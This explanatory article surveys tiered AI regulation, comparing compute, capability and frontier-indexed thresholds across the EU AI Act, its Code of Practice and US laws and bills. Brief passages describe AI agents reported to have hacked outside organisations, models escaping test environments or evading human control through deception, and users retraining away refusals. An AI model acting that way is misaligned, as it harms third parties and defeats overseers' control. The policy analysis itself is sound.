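# Tiered AI regulation: a fixed hazard floor combined with a top tier that follows the frontier

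## How rules decide which AI models to cover

Tiered AI regulation sorts AI models into groups and places heavier duties on the developers of some groups than of others. It mostly covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers train these models on very large bodies of data, and other people then use them for writing, programming, scientific research and much else. Because a general-purpose model has no single use to inspect, regulators must first decide which models deserve attention, often before the models exist. Most rules use a threshold to decide. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 computing operations, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used 10^26.

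Some rules have one threshold and others have several. A hybrid design has a lower tier meant to permanently cover any model with a given dangerous ability, and a top tier that moves with the most advanced models. It combines the two because each kind of threshold has weaknesses on its own.

### Why a rule needs a threshold

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. Other fields of law use many thresholds. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain recordkeeping duties. Any threshold is a little arbitrary, because risk usually rises gradually while the duties start all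 at once.

The main argument for exempting some models is cost. Duties on AI developers typically include testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting its files against theft and reporting serious incidents. Thorough testing takes experts a lot of work. Bommasani and colleagues consider incident reporting one of the cheaper duties, yet they cite an estimate that America's cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents. They think the benefits probably exceed that cost. It would make little sense to put the same duties on every model that a student or a start-up trains, when hardly any of those models could cause large-scale harm.

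Regulators cannot measure a model's danger in time to decide whether to cover it, though that would be the ideal test. A duty to guard a model against theft during training only helps if the developer knows beforehand that it applies, and at that point there is nothing to test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on how to define the models to be covered, found no rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. It made no firm recommendation but favored a definition that a developer could apply ahead of time, for example one based on the data, algorithms and computing that go into a model.

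### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would correspond to the number of operations a chip performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip used for AI training, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP in a week would take more than half a million of these chips.

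Lawmakers like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can calculate the compute before they begin. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold mostly exempts academics and small firms. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated the hardware cost at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding salaries and experiments.

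Compute matters to these rules because it is linked to danger. More compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, smoothly enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at real tasks, and greater ability means more harm if somebody misuses the model or it fails at work people rely on. Each of these links is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, a stand-in used because risk itself cannot be measured directly.

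A model's abilities can improve abruptly as its loss falls. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of marking answers simply right or wrong. That may be true, but *Frontier AI Regulation* reasonably argues that being right or wrong is often what matters, just as people want to know how often a self-driving car crashes.

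Small models can also be dangerous, but a compute threshold set for large language models would not cover them. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents.

Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results then determine most of the safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues are more skeptical of compute, but in practice their position leads to nearly the same rule. They advise against using compute alone and think it may work best as an easy first screen, if regulators use it at all.

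### Inputs, capabilities and position

A threshold can track an input such as compute, what a model can do, or how it compares with other models. Much of the argument over tiers is about which of these to track.

A capability threshold covers any model that can do a specified thing, such as find exploitable software flaws at a given level of skill. It is more closely tied to danger than a compute threshold is. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether a model needs more safeguards. In principle they would prefer to limit risk itself, as American aviation regulators do when they allow no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for that.

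Capabilities are a difficult basis for a rule because they are hard to establish. Developers can't test a model until it exists. A test that fails to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result. A developer who wants to avoid the rule can also choose tests that are unlikely to reveal an ability.

AI companies have recently taken an interest in pretraining loss, the loss a model reaches in the first stage of its training, as a measure that lies between compute and capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving Anthropic's own loss figures and some reservations about basing limits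 on loss. Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so two models with the same loss can differ considerably in what they can do.

A frontier-indexed threshold is set relative to the most advanced models, known as the frontier, and changes as they advance. Kumar and Manning (2025) sketch how one might work in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Every three months, the regulator identifies the training run that has used the most compute to date. Until the next update, the rule covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of that compute.

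Rules can also measure a model's distance from the frontier by its capabilities instead of its compute. The safety commitments that sixteen companies signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul defined frontier AI by capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". A British government definition from the year before had read "today's most advanced models", and Koessler and colleagues point out that dropping "today's" implies a frontier that moves. *Frontier AI Regulation* raised the possibility of covering only models likely to outperform the best one already shown to be harmless. Someone would then have to predict whether a new model with less compute and a better algorithm will outperform an old one.

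### Why a fixed compute line drifts

A fixed compute threshold stays the same until someone amends it, but the set of models it covers still changes, for two reasons that have opposite effects.

The compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, a pace at which a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. The computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has also doubled roughly every two years. As a result, more models cross a fixed compute threshold each year, including some from smaller developers and some that are well behind the frontier by the time they cross it. Kumar and Manning forecast this growth for fixed thresholds, but a roughly constant yearly count for a threshold tied to the largest training run. Cheaper chips allow more developers to afford to cross a fixed threshold, but they don't make any single model above it more dangerous.

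Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, rises as researchers find better model designs and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one and how much more a later model can do with the same compute. The fall in required compute undermines a fixed compute threshold, because equally capable models begin to fall below it. Estimates of that fall range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a developer could reach it with 10^25 in about two years at the slow end of that range, or in about seven months at the fast end. Even the slow rate is fast compared with legislation, and the range is too wide to support a reliable schedule for lowering the threshold.

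Some of the most capable models already fall under the higher of the two thresholds. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) was pessimistic about what this means for any international agreement that depends on monitoring compute. One commenter replied that the company's strongest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

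Developers can also train a smaller model and have it reason longer or try many answers to each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts. The thresholds now in force count only training compute, not the compute used to run the model.

A regulator with a single threshold cannot correct for both kinds of drift. Lowering the threshold keeps up with better algorithms but covers more and more small developers. Raising it spares them but excludes models as capable as the ones that prompted the rule. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma. They add that the threshold might have to fall as fast as efficiency improves, but no faster, and perhaps more slowly, since society may meanwhile get better at defending itself and the same capability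 would then do less harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a formula that lowers the threshold as benchmark scores improve, much as some sums of money in American law follow the consumer price index. That would address the capable models that fall below the threshold, but it would also increase the number of models above it.

### Two dangers and two tiers

Whether a threshold should stay fixed or move with the frontier depends on the danger it is meant to address. Kumar and Manning leave the choice open, writing that the merits of a frontier-indexed threshold depend partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute behind a model or from the amount relative to the frontier.

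A model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon poses an absolute hazard, a danger that comes with a given capability regardless of how many other models have it. The danger is just as great after a competitor releases a more capable model.

A novel frontier risk is a danger that may first appear in models more capable than any before, and that nobody has yet described or tested for. Examples are hard to give, because a danger that can be fully described no longer quite fits the definition. A close example would be a record-breaking model that is found, after release, to evade human control in a way none of its testers had thought to look for. The general worry is familiar, and Koessler and colleagues listed it in 2024 as one of the more speculative concerns about frontier AI, but no checklist could have included the particular method.

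A threshold suited to one of these dangers tends to miss the other. Suppose the only rule covers new models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, which stands at 10^26 FLOP. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that can help with the weapon is covered. A year and a half later, the largest run has reached 10^27 FLOP, the threshold has risen to 10^26, and an identical new model is not covered. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities would still cover it. But a list includes only the dangers its drafters knew about, so the most powerful model would be exempt if it had none of the listed capabilities, whatever else it could do.

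A hybrid rule combines a fixed hazard floor with a top tier that follows the frontier. The floor covers every model with a stated dangerous capability and does not rise when the frontier does. The top tier covers the few most advanced models, even if no test has found a problem with them, because they are the most likely to bring surprises. A model leaves the top tier when better models overtake it, but the floor still covers it if it has a listed capability. A law with fixed compute lines at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP has two tiers but is not a hybrid, because neither line stays matched to a particular hazard or to the frontier.

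A fixed floor will cover more models every year as the listed capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, and a moving top tier needs someone to track the frontier and update its threshold. Whether the two tiers can catch both dangers at a reasonable cost depends largely on how fast dangerous capabilities spread compared with society's defences against them, and on whether anyone can tell which tier a model belongs in. It also depends on how many models fall in each tier and on regulators' record of updating thresholds.

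## The EU AI Act's two tiers for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and has two tiers for general-purpose AI models. Companies must keep records on any general-purpose model they offer in the EU. For models "with systemic risk", they must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act defines this top tier by comparison with the most advanced models, as a frontier-indexed threshold would, but a model usually qualifies by reaching a fixed compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

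Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to their use, for example in hiring or policing, but its chapter on general-purpose models applies regardless of use. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, alone enforces that chapter, through its AI Office. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the power to fine companies followed a year later. Companies whose models were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to make it easier to apply, but did not change how models are sorted into tiers. The Commission's updated text marks no changes to Article 51 (classification) or Article 52 (procedure).

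### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It sets no numerical threshold, so companies with mid-sized language models could not easily tell whether the Act applied to them.

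Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

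The figure is based on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. The recital treats a model as general enough to qualify if it has at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22 FLOP, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples of smaller models were unrepresentative because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

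A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. An unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even below 10^23 FLOP. The test uses training compute as a rough sign of versatility and does not consider danger. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool that proposed known chemical weapons agents, would probably fall outside both tiers because it does one narrow job.

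The Act makes a model's "provider" responsible, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. The European Commission considers that a company modifying another's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the compute threshold for the original's tier instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the top tier and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for the lower one.

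The Commission made this threshold relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Someone who retrains an open-weight model to remove its safeguards would normally use far less compute. Because the one-third figure is only a guide, the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly alters the systemic risk. But someone relying on the figure would not realize that they had become a provider.

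When a company develops its own model further, the Commission treats every version built from the same large initial training run as one model. A version released under a new name is therefore not necessarily a new model in law.

### Three ways into the top tier

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The whole tier depends on a comparison in Article 3(64). Under that Article, a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities are at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models.

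A model can qualify simply by having such capabilities. Article 51 requires them to be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. It leaves the details to the European Commission, which had not yet worked them out when it issued its guidelines. This route has little practical effect for now, because the Commission says in an FAQ that it does not expect companies to notify it of models below 10^25 FLOP, or to follow the safety rules for those models, unless it has designated them.

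The Act relies mainly on training compute to identify models for its top tier. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 explains that people may not understand the full range of a model's capabilities until after its release, and that compute was one of the relevant approximations available when the Act came into force. It calls 10^25 an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

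Companies count compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, a company counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it must count nearly all the compute that improved the model's capabilities before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data (text or other material produced by an AI model). If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for tests, failed experiments and training separate models that grade the main model's answers does not count.

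The European Commission's exclusion for distillation matters a great deal for a hazard floor. A developer that distills a model, by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, does not have to count the compute that trained the larger model. It must count the compute used to produce the outputs unless they are publicly accessible, but that may be a small part of the total. A distilled model can therefore gain much of a top-tier model's ability and still be far below 10^25 FLOP. The exclusion has a practical reason, since a developer using another company's model may not know how much compute trained it.

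Companies' compute estimates may also be off by up to 30% in either direction. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used slightly more than 10^25.

The Commission can also designate a model for the top tier, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific advisory panel, if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute or its estimated cost, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Recital 111 adds the number of business and individual users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A company that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

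Designation could correct for distillation and better algorithms, because it does not require a minimum amount of compute. It is also the only way to cover a model that is well behind the frontier but still dangerous, since the European Commission may rely on "impact" instead of capabilities. In a question-and-answer document, the Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time" or from others with an equivalent impact. But the Act does not list the dangerous abilities that would justify a designation, or require the Commission to designate a model that has them.

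### Notifying the Commission and contesting the tier

A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. In practice the notice is often due before training begins, because the Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute before they start the main run. That leaves time to discuss the model's testing and security. In the notification, the company gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep tracking the total, because later training can still push the model past the threshold.

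The company can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model does not match the most advanced models. The company must supply the evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. It considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and the model's actual or predicted performance.

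A company cannot leave the top tier by showing that its model has safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, because the Commission regards such a model as still posing a systemic risk, which the company is managing. This is sensible because a user may get around the refusals or, with an open-weight model, train them away.

A company that contests its model's placement in the tier must still meet the tier's duties from the moment the model meets the condition until the Commission tells the company that it has accepted the arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must let the company respond to a draft decision. Even if the Commission accepts them, the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

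The Commission writes in its guidelines that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, and that it expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". On this reading, "recorded in the most advanced models" refers to the most advanced models at the time of notification, not those of 2024. A company therefore needs to show only that its new model is not among them, even if the model would have led the field two years before.

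### The duties of each tier

Article 53 sets the basic duties, Article 54 adds one for companies outside the EU, and Article 55 adds the duties for models with systemic risk. Some of the basic duties do not apply to free and open-source models.

| Duty | Article | General-purpose model | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | 53 | Yes | No | Yes |
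| Give information to companies that build on the model | 53 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | 52 | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | 55 | No | No | Yes |
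| Assess and reduce systemic risks | 55 | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | 55 | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and attack | 55 | No | No | Yes |

The lower tier helps other companies and the authorities understand a model, and it protects copyright holders. The technical documentation must describe how the provider tested the model and what the results were, so the AI Office could learn of a dangerous ability if the provider tested for it. However, the lower tier does not require providers to test for dangerous abilities. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a short guide for companies, lists risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity as obligations only for models with systemic risk.

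The open-source exemption assumes that a published model is already fairly transparent. Its parameters reveal little about its training data, however, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. To qualify, a company must publish the parameters along with information on the model's architecture and use, and it must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence does not qualify, and neither does one that requires further permission once a product reaches a certain number of users. Many open-weight models are therefore not open-source in the Act's sense. A licence may still include proportionate safety terms that restrict use in areas where it would pose a significant risk to the public.

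The exemption does not apply in the top tier. A company that publishes a model with systemic risk has all ten duties in the table, except appointing a representative if it is based in the EU. This matters because a company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Below the top tier, a company that publishes its model has fewer duties than one that keeps it behind a paid service, whatever the model can do.

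The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Two models in practice

Suppose a Canadian start-up trains a language model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and offers it for download in the EU. That is five times the Commission's guide figure, and the model can generate text, so it is almost certainly general-purpose. It is only a twentieth of the compute needed for the presumption of systemic risk, so the start-up doesn't have to notify anyone. If the licence is free and open-source, the start-up needs only a copyright policy and a published summary of its training content. If it charges businesses for a licence, it must also prepare the two sets of documentation and appoint a representative in the EU. Either way, it doesn't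 have to check whether the model could help somebody make a weapon.

That is reasonable only as long as models of this size are harmless. At the rates of algorithmic progress given in *The Closing Window*, threefold to sixtyfold a year, a new model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would match one trained today with 10^25 FLOP in between nine months and two years nine months. Unless the Commission designated it, the new model would have only the lower tier's duties, even though its capabilities would be those that now put a model in the top tier.

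Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will cross the threshold, most likely before the run starts. It takes on the duties of both tiers, and publishing the model under a free licence would not reduce them. If another company modified the model using more than 10^25 FLOP, it would itself become a provider, and the Act would presume that the modified model also had high-impact capabilities.

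The company might contest the tier if several competitors have trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP and its forecasts put its own model well behind them on every major benchmark. It would send the forecasts with its notification and keep evaluating and securing the model while the Commission decides. If the Commission agreed that the model was not among the most advanced, the extra duties would end. If the model were also released under a free and open-source licence, the company would gain the exemption and have only the same two duties as the start-up, even though its model used 60 times as much compute.

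### How close the Act comes to a hybrid

On paper, the Act has only one of the hybrid's two parts, a top tier defined to follow the most advanced models. A model can enter this tier even if no test has found a specific danger, which suits novel frontier risks. The Act lacks the other part, a hazard floor. Its lower tier covers many models, but it covers them because they are versatile, and it mainly requires documentation.

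The Act's definitions make this gap hard to fill. They tie systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which are the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a new model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon but is not close to the frontier, its provider can argue that it has no high-impact capabilities and so, by definition, no systemic risk. The Commission would have a good case for designating the model based on its impact, but someone would first have to discover the ability, and the provider would have had no duty to look for it.

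The fixed threshold partly hides the problem. As long as it stays at 10^25 FLOP and few companies contest their classification, new models above it remain in the top tier however far the frontier moves. The threshold then acts as a floor, so a dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP stays covered. The floor is crude, though, because it misses efficient models below it and covers harmless ones above it.

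Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and the Commission's guide for companies describes the threshold as under review. The Article does not specify whether to raise or lower it. It mentions both algorithmic improvements, which favor a lower threshold, and better hardware, which favors a higher one if the tier is to stay limited to the most advanced models. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would bring it closer to the definition and spare companies behind the frontier the top tier's obligations. It would also move new models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP into a tier with no test for hazards. If the lower tier had a hazard floor, the Commission could raise the threshold and those models would still face such a test.

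The top tier also lacks the regular exit that a hybrid would give to models overtaken by better ones. The Act lets a company argue at notification that its model doesn't belong in the tier, and it lets the provider of a designated model ask for reassessment every six months. It sets no such schedule for a model that entered through the compute presumption and has since fallen behind. That model might still leave the tier later, because the European Commission may consider information that arrives after the notification and may set conditions for reopening a case.

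The tier's movement therefore depends mostly on the Commission's decisions about individual models. The Commission has to accept rebuttals to remove models that trail the frontier, and designate efficient models below the threshold to add them to the tier. The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

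There is little public sign of such decisions so far. The Commission's FAQ, its guide for companies and its page on the enforcement powers that began in August 2026 do not name any model that it has designated or any whose provider has rebutted the presumption. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but it also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so some decisions may not be public. The EU did designate ChatGPT in August 2026, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that covers large online platforms and search engines (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That designation does not show which AI Act tier the models behind the chatbot are in.

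### Absolute levels in the Code of Practice

The Act requires companies in the top tier to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify how much risk is too much. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses this. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission accepted it as adequate in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed. For signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

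Measure 4.1 of that chapter asks companies to define "systemic risk tiers". These are levels of danger within a single kind of risk, unlike the Act's two tiers, which sort whole models. A company must define its levels by what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached so far. The Code requires such levels for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if levels are unsuitable.

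For biological weapons, a company might set one level at helping a novice reproduce a known pathogen and a higher level at helping experts design a new one. It then explains what safeguards would make the risk acceptable at each level, and uses that analysis to decide whether to continue developing or selling the model. These levels are absolute, so a competitor's release does not change which one a model has reached.

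The Code contains something very like the hazard levels missing from the Act, but applies them only to models already in the top tier. The start-up in the example above never has to define a level, and the large company can stop once it successfully contests its classification. A hazard floor would have to use the dangerous ability itself to determine which models the rule covers.

Each company also writes its own levels. Two companies could set the first biological level at different points and both comply, provided each can justify its choice. This flexibility has some value while testing methods are immature, but it leaves the EU without a common hazard threshold that it could extend to smaller models. The Code is more prescriptive about who inside a company must manage these risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by the European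 Commission, lists four separate roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that have not yet reached the market, although new frontier risks may appear in them first. The European Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run and that the safety duties last for its whole life. It also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. But the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research and development before release. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews,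 2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If it does not, a company that had notified the Commission of a model months earlier could still have no duty under the Act to report what the model did during a test.

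## Tiered designs in US law, federal bills and policy proposals

American tiers are mostly based on the company, whereas the EU's are based on the model. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the most detailed bill in Congress, start from a single compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and add duties for developers with more revenue or larger budgets. Such a law can have two or three tiers but only one threshold that depends on the model.

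None of the main US laws, bills and proposals fully combines a fixed hazard floor with a top tier that follows the frontier. Several have something like one of these, but not both.

### Two withdrawn federal rules

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on "dual-use foundation models", defined partly by their capabilities. Besides being large and broadly trained, a model had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, and the European Commission takes the same position on its top tier.

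That definition could have served as a hazard floor, but a developer could not apply it before training a model. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and set compute thresholds to apply until it did. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. They had to describe their training plans, their protections for the model's weights (its trained parameters) and their safety test results.

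The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because models of DNA and proteins are much smaller than chatbots but may be more directly useful for designing a pathogen. It shows that a rule can set a separate threshold for one danger. But the type of training data is still only a proxy for danger. The order covered a harmless protein model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations but not a chatbot trained with 10^25, even if the chatbot could explain a lot about viruses. It would also have missed MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool that proposed chemical weapons agents, because MegaSyn worked with small molecules rather than biological sequences.

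President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had published the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not apply to open-weight models, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

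Suppose every closed model above 10^26 operations is stronger than the best open-weight model, so all of them need a licence. If a developer then publishes the weights of a stronger model, any closed model weaker than that one becomes exempt.

This makes sense for an export control, because a licence cannot keep a foreign government from getting a capability it can download. The same design would be counterproductive for safety duties, because each dangerous open release would leave fewer models under the rule. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

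### The three state laws

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold, still added nothing for smaller models and required less of developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign laws, finds the same pattern across the states, with the most demanding bills failing and modest ones that mirror what companies already do becoming law.

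SB 53's lower tier covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These "frontier developers" must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk. They may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

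The law defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it handles that risk. It must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models that it uses internally. Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A company with less revenue can train a model of any size and must give the state little more than two kinds of report.

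Both tiers depend on the same compute threshold, and a company's framework has to cover only its frontier models. That excludes most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, which used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic may still be a large frontier developer because of another model, and it may apply its framework to all its models, but it isn't required to include those below the threshold.

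The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had wider coverage, because it included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That provision addressed a gap that the EU's rules leave open, though only for fairly expensive distillations. Amendments in March 2026 replaced most of the text with language close to California's, including the $500 million revenue line. The main differences from California's law are that companies have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and that large developers must register with the state. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

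Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and has similar tiers. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An independent audit makes a safety framework more credible but does not change which models it covers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three let the company judge how much danger is acceptable.

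### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act would apply the state approach nationally and add a third tier. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. It succeeded a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year block on state laws that regulate how companies develop AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

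The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Read literally, this might make a small company a frontier developer if it fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model, because the original run counts toward the total. The EU's guide figure of one-third of the original compute avoids that result.

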